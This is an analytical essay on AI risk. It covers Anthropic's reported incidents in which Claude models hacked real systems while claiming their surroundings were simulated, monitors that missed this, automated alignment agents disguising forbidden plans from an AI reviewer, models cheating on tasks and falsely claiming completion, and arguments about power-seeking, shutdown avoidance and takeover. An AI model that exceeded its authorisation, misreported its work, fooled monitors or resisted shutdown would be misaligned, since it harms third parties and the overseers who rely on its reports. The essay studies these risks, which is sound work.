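Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the outside partner that built the exercises had left it connected by mistake. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It studied three of the four in depth and found that they had different causes.

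Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model's main fault was this mistaken assumption, made worse by its failure to check. When Anthropic replayed the exercise with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

An unreleased research model wrongly concluded that it was working inside a copy of the entire internet. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, which also suggests that its behaviour was an error. But it carried on in most of Anthropic's replays, so the company thinks it may have stopped the first time by luck.

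Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Throughout, its output repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

Anthropic at first accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later tested it. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought nothing was real, stronger signs of reality should have stopped it. Clearer signs made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic also showed pieces of the evidence to copies of the model that knew nothing of the task so far, and these were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model in the exercise seems to have been taking a shortcut and reading the evidence in whatever way allowed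 it to continue.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. The company was judging its own products, though METR has begun an independent investigation. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer, which is a reason not to take its statements at face value. Faulty equipment cannot explain all the unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the same model again took such actions in a separate test, when the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access.

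The faults have since become less common. In a simulated version of the earlier exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do real harm. Anthropic also found that extra alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement.

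But Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems, which looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have missed Mythos 5's misbehaviour entirely, because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

### What the companies' risk ratings rest on

On 24 July, six days before it disclosed the first incidents, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. In it, the company reported no new concerning alignment properties and repeated its earlier judgement that another model, Claude Fable 5, posed "very low alignment risk". The incidents show that the tests behind such ratings can miss important faults. They don't prove the ratings wrong, because a model that takes reckless shortcuts may still pose little risk of catastrophe if it isn't capable enough to cause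 one.

The ratings may also be weak evidence about stronger systems. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 claims that the model has no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and could not have undermined the tests for such goals. One reason it gives is that the model is unreliable at complex tasks. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable, and it would not apply to a superintelligence.

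The trend is also somewhat worrying. Anthropic described the risk from Opus 4.8 as very low but higher than the risk from its models before Mythos Preview. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.8* argues that alignment methods are improving more slowly than capabilities, so the danger will keep rising even while nothing terrible happens.

### AI that repairs AI

AI can also help correct faults like these. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and flattery. For each failure, five agents read earlier research, devised training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each method could use about half an hour on one advanced chip. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions.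 The evaluator rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If training raised an honesty score from 60% to 70%, for example, it would close a quarter of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method therefore had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero.

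The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never worked on, in most of the simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. But in two later runs on flattery, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the AI, because each researcher had to submit an idea without testing it, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents' low running cost, about $4 an hour, and their ability to keep trying still matter.

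The experiment most relevant to superintelligence used a weaker AI to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scored two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a test of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training before Sonnet 5 began.

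The automated researchers also took shortcuts. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but a few tried to get a forbidden plan past the AI reviewer by disguising it.

These results are grounds for optimism about errors and shortcuts that researchers can already describe and measure. They are much weaker evidence about lasting goals, because an AI hiding such a goal would also try to score well. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and Jose and Stastny's experiment is a good reason to check.

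### One try

People learned about all these faults from failures they could survive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one try with the first AI able to take over, because people would not survive its failure and so could not learn from it. In the online supplement to their book, which Kraus summarises, they compare relying on earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth.

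The book also draws comparisons with nuclear reactors and computer security. In a reactor, a small change can set off a reaction that grows faster than the operators can respond. In computer security, a clever attacker looks for the one unusual case that the designers forgot, and a misaligned superintelligence might itself be the attacker.

Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. Its tests did not include a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs of whether it was real. The company added one only after Claude had attacked real systems. If a superintelligence had a fault that only a real failure could reveal, people might not get a chance to add a test for it afterward.

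Critics reply that each generation of AI could help align the next, and Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is a small example of how this might work. The incidents also support their view, because the misbehaviour was mostly visible and happened while people could still study it and train newer models to behave better.

The worry remains that an AI would hide its real goal until it was strong enough to win. None of the incidents revealed such a goal, but this is only weak evidence against the worry, since today's systems would gain little by waiting.

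Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI can do alignment research. They think an AI clever enough to find a solution would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to be useful but safe enough not to kill anyone. Chen and colleagues have since got limited but useful work from AIs that could not have taken over the world. Checking the answers is a more difficult problem.

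### Mistakes that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that a plan to automate alignment research could fail even if no AI involved is scheming. In this plan, people first make sure that one generation of AI agents is not scheming. Those agents help to align the next generation and to estimate how likely it is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, the new generation takes over the work, and people gradually hand over more of the research.

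Researchers can't directly measure whether a very powerful AI is safe by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to estimate its safety from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and they have no known correct answers to check these estimates against. Training makes the problem worse, because if people reward AI agents for research that looks right, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

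Current models already make mistakes of this sort. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on programming tasks that had no solution. Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of such tasks, and in 29% of cases GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. An engineer can catch that false claim by running the program, but there is no check that simple for a claim that the next AI is safe.

Researchers can also go wrong by treating pieces of evidence as independent when they aren't. Suppose they run five tests, each of which would miss a scheming AI 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it one time in 100,000. But if they all fail for the same reason, perhaps because the AI recognises when people are testing it, all five will miss it 10% of the time. Copies of one model are especially likely to share blind spots, so ten thousand studies by the same AI could give much less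 assurance than ten thousand independent ones.

Scientists in other fields have been able to correct shared mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers may not correct theirs in time, because a mistake could lead a company to release a misaligned AI before anyone discovered the error.

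They see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on research tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks people can't check. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller parts that people can check, though nobody yet has a good way to recombine the parts when their errors are related. Until one of these works, the risk accumulates with repeated handovers. If each handover independently had a 2% chance of an undetected failure, ten handovers would have about an 18% chance of at least one. At 10% each, the chance would be about 65%.

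### How the speed of takeoff changes the answer

Researchers could lower the risk of each handover by spending longer on it, but a faster takeoff would leave them less time. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, AI takes about seven weeks to gain the two points that separate Sonnet 5 from the model it helped to align. If progress were ten times as fast, that would take about five days, and Sonnet 5's 60 hours of work would take up half of that time.

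Faster progress would weaken careful outside checks more. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents is due to last at least eight weeks. AI gains about two points in that time at today's pace. At ten times the pace, it would gain about 22, more than the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, so the investigators would be explaining the behaviour of a model the company had long since replaced.

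Chan and colleagues point out that safety research would also speed up if AI did it. This could be enough for alignment to keep up with ability where researchers can measure a fault in minutes, as they could in most of Chen's experiments. But Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them. Ability is often quicker to measure, so it could improve faster than alignment even if AI worked equally hard on both.

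Ord gives several reasons why rapid self-improvement would be dangerous. One is that AI would speed up its own development more than it sped up safety research, a company's deliberations or society's response. Another is that larger jumps between models would leave people no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. The reply to the one-try argument depends on people learning from those systems, so it is weakest if takeoff is fast.

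Ord also worries that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. The plan for each generation to align the next would then pass the fault along. People would have the best chance of noticing if they still did much of the research themselves, but Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over that work, people could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to catch the problem. Ord adds that a fast takeoff would put the leading company further ahead, so its rivals might have no AI strong enough to help check what it had built.

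A slow takeoff would give people time to investigate each failure before the first dangerous system arrived. The faults of 2026 suggest this time would help, because Anthropic made one of the worst considerably rarer within months. They also suggest some faults will persist, since the newer models still took harmful actions in 30% of the replays, and Anthropic says reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models improve. Researchers might well solve such problems given years, but in a takeoff lasting weeks they would have to rely on methods that had only partly worked on much weaker systems.

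## Why an AI with almost any goal might seek power

Training could give an AI a wrong goal that sounds harmless, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. The AI could still be dangerous, because some means of calculating pi, such as gaining power, would also help with almost any other goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means.

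The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro expected such tendencies in systems of any design, unless the designers deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named five means that would be useful for a wide range of goals, and so likely to attract many intelligent agents. The AI that calculates pi would have a reason to want all of them:

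- **Survival:** it can't calculate anything once someone has switched it off.
- **Unchanged goals:** if its developers retrain it to write poetry, it will stop calculating pi.
- **Better cognition:** a cleverer AI could find faster methods.
- **Better technology:** more efficient chips would produce more digits from the same electricity.
- **Resources:** with more chips and energy, it could calculate more digits.

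Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goals is in a sense more basic than survival. An AI could accept deletion if a copy with the same goals carried on. But he allows that an agent might sometimes change its goals. For example, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to make deals.

### Counting the goals that favour power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) presented a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that makes no assumptions about instincts. They were answering some critics who say that people who fear power-hungry machines are projecting human instincts onto them.

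An AI has two buttons. The first shuts it down permanently, which is outcome S. The second keeps it running and lets it choose one of three other permanent outcomes, A, B or C. The AI cares only about which outcome it ends up with, and we know nothing about its goal, so we give each outcome a random score. There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes:

- S comes first in 6 rankings, and the first button is best.
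- A, B or C comes first in 18 rankings, and the second button is best.

The second button is therefore best for 75% of goals. If that button kept 999 outcomes open instead of three, it would be best for 99.9% of them. An AI with one of these goals would avoid shutdown even if it didn't value its own life, because it prefers one of the other outcomes.

Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in state s as:

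power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the score of the current state, and V(s) is the total score the agent can collect from then on if it acts perfectly. The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values each step compared with the one before. The average is over all the goals the agent might have. In the example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the AI's power is 0.5 after shutdown, the average of one random score. Its power is 0.75 with three outcomes open, the average of the highest of three random scores.

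The theorem also holds when the scores are unevenly spread. Any four different scores, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and the highest score goes to A, B or C in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for agents that maximise their long-run average score. For any state in which an agent could stay for ever, at least as many arrangements of the scores favour ending up somewhere else as favour staying there. Shutdown is usually a state of this kind, and it also cuts the agent off from all the others.

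The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state, and that it always takes the best action for its goal. In the result, "most" goals means most arrangements of scores, with each arrangement counted equally. Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power, and they only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

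### Why more options need not mean power over people

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also assumes that an AI's desires are random, but reaches much less alarming conclusions. In a single choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. The 75% figure depends on the AI later choosing between A, B and C itself. If a die made that choice instead, the AI would prefer the second button only half the time.

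Gallow agrees that an AI that gets to choose again will tend to prefer actions that leave it more choices. But those actions can also risk its life. Suppose an AI can either take a safe option that leaves it no further choices, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible choices later, so an AI with random desires would probably prefer to play.

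Having more choices is also different from controlling people. Other people force decisions on an agent, so an AI might face fewer choices in a world without them. Even if random desires made killing everyone more likely than taking up gardening, both could still be very unlikely.

Gallow finds a general bias towards only one of Bostrom's five means, keeping the same desires. Suppose an AI can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will make it choose the first prize. It may care whether its desires change as well as which prize it gets, so there are three possible results, two of which require it to keep its desires. If each result is equally likely to be the one it likes best, it has a two in three chance of keeping its desires.

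Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much the theorem depends on how we count outcomes. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a set of harmless mental states that the AI can move between but never leave. If Dreamland contained nine states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, and the second button still led to three outcomes, 9 of the 12 equally likely favourites would be in Dreamland. By the same argument, 75% of AIs would then choose Dreamland.

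If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But I find it more plausible that the prediction is wrong because a sensible AI would see little difference between the nine states. In that case, counting states is a poor way to predict the AI's behaviour, which weakens the theorem considerably.

### Trained systems are neither random nor optimal

Like the counting arguments about training, the theorem doesn't show which goals training would produce. Even if 18 of 24 rankings favour staying on, developers can try to train an AI to have one of the other six. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to reward the right things, but warn that rewards that don't encourage dangerous power-seeking may be hard to find.

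Real AIs also don't choose perfectly, as the agents in the proof do. You could buy the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery, because you don't know which ticket to buy. Similarly, a trained AI might never discover a route to power that a perfect agent would take.

This is only modestly reassuring, since even an imperfect AI could realise that it can't finish a task after someone switches it off. Bostrom's informal argument still applies to an AI that plans ahead and cares about the result. The theorem adds little except to show that avoiding shutdown doesn't require a human-like survival instinct.

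### Wanting power and seizing it

The argument for extinction needs more than a reason to want power. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So an agent can value power without pursuing it, or pursue it without being willing to ruin everyone else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country may seek power without trying to destroy all its rivals, partly because it may care a little about their people.

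Thorstad thinks an AI would have to be very badly misaligned to seek power at any cost. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would have a wrong goal, but that goal wouldn't give it a reason to overthrow anyone. He also thinks language models understand morality too well to make the cruder mistakes that people fear. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

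The chatbot's answer is weak evidence, because models can correctly describe how to behave and then act differently. But Thorstad is right in his main point that whether an AI would disempower people depends on everything it cares about, not only on how useful power would be.

### Goals that would weaken the pull

Developers might also be able to choose goals that give an AI less reason to seek power, even if they can't describe human values perfectly.

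**Goals limited in time.** Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to bring you milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. In the button example, an AI that cared only about the next step would compare shutdown with the moment after pressing the second button, and random scores would favour each equally often. But the time limit has to be strict. Bostrom notes that an AI that cares less about the distant future might still keep expanding indefinitely, because it would also care less about the distant costs.

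**Goals limited in scope.** Bostrom thinks an AI that cared only about what happens on Earth could still want resources from space, to build defences around the planet or computers to plan how best to use it.

**Goals that are easy to satisfy.** Bostrom warns that even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips might never stop, because it could always check its count again. Suppose it is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first three checks raise its confidence by 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 percentage points. If the AI didn't mind checking at all, it would check forever. If it disliked each check as much as losing 0.05 points of confidence, it would stop after two. So a modest goal works much better if the AI also dislikes using resources, or if it treats 99% as good enough.

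**Aversion to risk.** Suppose an AI can obey people and get 100 units of something it wants, or attempt a takeover that brings 10,000 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An AI that maximises the average amount would attempt the takeover if its chance of success were above 1%. A risk-averse AI might value each amount by its square root. Obedience would then be worth 10 and a successful takeover 100, so the AI would need a chance above 10%. Aversion to risk would therefore deter attempts that were likely to fail, but would do little to deter an AI that was almost certain to succeed.

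A firm rule against deceiving people or breaking into their computers could keep an AI from doing either, however much it would gain. But it is hard to make such a rule cover the right cases. An AI that persuaded itself that real systems were simulated, as Mythos 5 seems to have done, could attack them while sincerely believing it was following a rule against attacking real systems.

An AI that let people change its goals or switch it off would give them a chance to fix other mistakes. But most goals seem to give an AI a reason to resist, since a goal is usually less likely to be achieved if the AI stops pursuing it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes part of this reasoning, arguing that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If this is right, developers could build an AI that is both highly intelligent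 and willing to have its goals changed. They would still have to train that willingness into it, because an AI could choose to protect its goals even if rationality didn't require it to.

### What changes as an AI becomes more capable

Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that people's restraint is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave. Most people couldn't take over the world and would suffer for trying. A very capable AI would have more to gain, because it could put vast resources to use, and would risk less, because it would be less likely to fail. Bostrom argues that with advanced enough technology, an AI could begin to colonise space by building one self-copying probe, so even a small benefit would justify the resources used. He is less sure what an AI would do if it faced rivals of similar strength.

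Gallow objects that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so nobody can say that more intelligent agents sacrifice less to gain power without making assumptions about their desires. For example, an AI that wants to calculate pi might count every minute spent on conquest as a loss.

I think the objection is only partly right. Greater ability makes any plan faster and more likely to work, whatever the AI wants. If the chance of a successful takeover rose from 5% to 90%, even the risk-averse AI in the example would change its mind. But an AI that cared about people, or firmly refused to harm them, would have the same reason to hold back at 90% as at 5%.

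## Whether a superintelligence could overpower or kill humanity

An AI with a reason to seize power would still need the means. It might be able to take control of the world but not kill most people, or kill most people but not everyone. The argument for extinction depends on the ability to kill everyone, which evidence of the lesser abilities doesn't establish. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in widely scattered places and very different circumstances, so some might adapt even after an unprecedented global disaster.

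### Control, mass death and extinction

Taking control can require few deaths. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory gives the example of Rotterdam, where German bombing killed about 1,150 people in 1940, or about 0.01% of the Netherlands' population of 9 million. The country then surrendered. The death toll leaves out soldiers who had died in the days before, and the Germans already had an army in the country to enforce the surrender. But conquerors usually win by breaking resistance, long before they have killed most of the population.

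A loss of control might also be temporary. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which people could regain control at extreme cost from cases in which they could not regain it at all. Only the second kind would give an AI unlimited time to act.

Killing everyone is far harder than killing most people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American think tank RAND, notes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, an attack would have to kill about 99.99994% of the population. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, because they would already have survived whatever killed everyone else.

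An AI would have another reason to hold back because it would depend on human labour. People mine the fuel, repair the power lines, replace broken chips and run the factories that make new ones. If an AI killed them before it had machines to do this work, it would soon lose its electricity. It would have no use for farms or schools, but it would need some of the most complicated factories in the world. So an AI that planned ahead would probably take control first and then build up its own workforce, and only after that could it do without people.

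### RAND's three cases

Vermeer led the small team behind RAND's May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length. The team studied only whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for such a scenario.

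**Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Some people would survive even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, because there are too few to irradiate all the farmland and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

The team thought that engineered diseases could probably come close to killing everyone they reached. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to find and kill them some other way. The team didn't say this was likely, but didn't rule it out.

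**Geoengineering.** Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap much more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible counterexample to the team's hypothesis, though it finds it unclear how AI would be instrumental. Someone would have to manufacture the gases on a huge scale without others noticing and stopping it.

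In all three cases, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover its plan
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

The report concludes that extinction would be plausible in any of these cases only if someone tried to cause it, and that even then they would face great obstacles. Vermeer says it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone. He rejects shutting down AI development, because people greatly value its benefits, but recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety.

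Some of these obstacles may be smaller than they look. The objective could come from a person. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts describe two broad dangers, one of which is people using AI as a weapon. The RAND report says that an attacker could combine methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. An AI could also use methods that the RAND team didn't consider.

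The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection is that RAND's team should have treated an AI taking control as the first step. An AI that had already taken control could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. It would no longer need to hide, and it could order people to build the machines that would replace them. It might even cause extinction without intending to, if its industry made the planet uninhabitable. RAND's study is good evidence that an AI would struggle to kill everyone while people still ran the world. It provides much less evidence about what an AI could do after taking control, so the risk of extinction depends heavily on whether an AI could do that.

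### The case that it would win

Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. A reader's summary of his book, *Superintelligence* (2020), reports that he thought a lead of months might be enough, because the AI could use that time to stop rivals from catching up. He thought this could happen even without a fast takeoff, since progress would speed up once AI did most of the work of improving itself.

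Such an AI would act as many copies at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run about 20 million copies of an AI with a researcher's skill. Human conspiracies are hard to keep secret, partly because the members want different things and any of them might talk. Copies with the same goal would have less reason to betray one another. OpenAI's agents showed a crude form of this cooperation when they attacked Hugging Face together, although they left records that investigators could read.

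The copies could also do a lot without robots. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people, who might never learn whom they were working for. It could also influence what people believe, which Hackenburg's experiments suggest AI is already good at. If a government had put AI in charge of its drones and security systems, the AI might not have to defeat an army. RAND warns in separate work on robotics that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control.

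Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with Stockfish fairly answers critics who see no danger because no one can describe how the AI would win. But chess players start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had only a king against a full set, a competent amateur would beat it. A new superintelligence would start with no army, factories or legal authority, and we don't know how large a handicap greater intelligence can overcome.

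### What could stop it

An AI that thinks faster than people can't speed up all physical work to match. *Superintelligence 6* gives Kevin Kelly's version of this objection, which is that slower processes would soon hold up progress. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop, seven of them spent thinking and three spent building and testing. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as people would cut the seven years to less than a month, but the project would still take more than three years. During that time the AI would have to buy materials, run experiments and keep people from noticing.

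A superintelligence might need fewer experiments than humans do, and it could run some of them at the same time. It could also choose a plan that needs no new technology. Slow experiments are a serious obstacle to a plan that relies on an unknown form of nanotechnology, but a much smaller one to a plan that relies on hacking, money and persuasion.

Other AIs might also obstruct a takeover. If several companies had systems of similar strength, an AI that tried to take over would risk defeat by the others, and they might have good reason to expose it. But this would help people only if at least some of the rivals were on their side. Misaligned AIs might prefer to agree to divide what people now control among themselves.

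Defenders would also have AI, as well as the data centres, power supply and armies. They could use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their computers before an attacker found them. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the defenders have missed, and if the defenders were using copies of the attacking model, they couldn't be sure the copies would side with them. They might also not know who was attacking. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their most pressing needs was to find out who was responsible. A government that wrongly blamed another country could start a war with it and do nothing to stop the AI.

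### How the leader's advantage depends on speed

The same lead in time can be trivial or overwhelming. Suppose the leading AI is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and that the rival stays three months behind as both improve. The leader's advantage then depends on how quickly ability doubles:

| Ability doubles every | Doublings in three months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
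| Three months | 1 | 2 times |
| Month | 3 | 8 times |
| Week | 13 | About 8,200 times |

A leader with a small advantage would probably lose to a coalition of everyone else. A leader thousands of times as capable as its rivals might be able to ignore the coalition, but only if its ability translated into power, and an AI that is 8,200 times as good at research doesn't have 8,200 times as many factories. The assumption of a constant delay may also be wrong. Rivals could catch up by copying the leader's methods, or fall further behind if the leader kept its best models secret and used them to improve itself.

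In a slow takeoff, the leader would have to turn a modest advantage into control while others watched. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued by analogy with historical cases that this could happen, though he called it at best one argument among many. Slow progress would give defenders time to protect what mattered most, but it would also give governments and companies time to hand more of their work to AI, including their own defense.

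### Losing control without an attack

People could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to function. People have some influence through voting and choosing what to buy, but also because others need their work. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, people could lose the influence their work gives them, even if each AI did what its owner asked.

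In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI replaced workers, most of that money would go elsewhere. A company that required people to check its AI's decisions would be slower than its competitors and might go out of business, so even managers who disliked the change would have a strong reason to accept it.

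Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can give its citizens less attention because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Even a dictator needs security forces, and replacing human soldiers with AI might remove the risk that they refuse to fire on a crowd. AI surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it began.

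The argument about culture is similar. Ideas that badly harmed the people who held them have tended to die out, because the communities that adopted them failed. AIs could keep such ideas alive and spread them, however much the ideas harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would make people more dependent on the state just as the state becomes less dependent on them. Losing influence in one area can make it harder to resist losing it in another, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

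Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers the scenario too one-sided because it includes feedback that makes the problem worse but omits feedback that would limit it, such as strikes, new political movements and changes in government policy. He thinks large social conflict is likely well before people lose all their influence. This makes a smooth decline less plausible, but people could still lose the conflict, especially if AI had already taken over policing.

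*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the probability of gradual disempowerment about ten times lower than that of a catastrophe from misaligned AI or from an extreme concentration of power in a few people's hands. It also argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. If AIs served the people they worked for, those people could ask them to warn of the danger and help prevent it.

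*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues in reply that loyal AIs might still fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. Several states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still be unable to agree, because each fears that a deal would leave it weaker later. The paper presents this as uncertain. The outcome depends on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together, which no one has been able to test.

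### Whether gradual disempowerment would end in extinction

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can turn into the second even in a booming economy. Suppose the economy grows 200-fold while people's share of all income falls from 100% to 1%. Their income doubles, but if land prices rise as fast as the economy grows, they can afford only a hundredth as much land as before. AI companies could outbid them for energy and raw materials in the same way, and firms might stop making things that only people need.

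Kulveit and colleagues say that this "could plausibly lead to human extinction". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which displaced workers can no longer afford what they need to survive. But poverty would not kill everyone. Landowners would grow richer as the price of land rose, unless they lost their property or the state stopped protecting it. The owners of AI companies would be among the last to go hungry, and some communities grow their own food and hardly depend on markets. All of these people would die only if AI-run industry took over or ruined even the land they live on, and nobody had enough influence left to prevent it.

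Gradual disempowerment is therefore a more convincing route to takeover than to extinction. But it would remove two of the obstacles to extinction that RAND identified. By the end of the process, AI would control the important physical systems, and machines would maintain the AI. If an AI with bad goals existed then or emerged later, it could get rid of people without endangering itself.

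## Whether humans would survive an AI takeover

If a misaligned AI controlled the armies, factories and power stations, and nobody could switch it off, human survival would depend mostly on the AI's goals. It might kill people even if it had no goal of harming them, or let them live despite having ignored its makers' wishes.

### Why it might kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI completely indifferent to people. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Plants and animals store energy that an AI could burn as fuel. It would also want the Sun's energy, and if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. The Sun has far more energy than Earth's plants and animals, but the AI could take both.

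In a reply under the post, Christiano says pollution is a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere, because an AI that built industry as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill a lot of people by accident.

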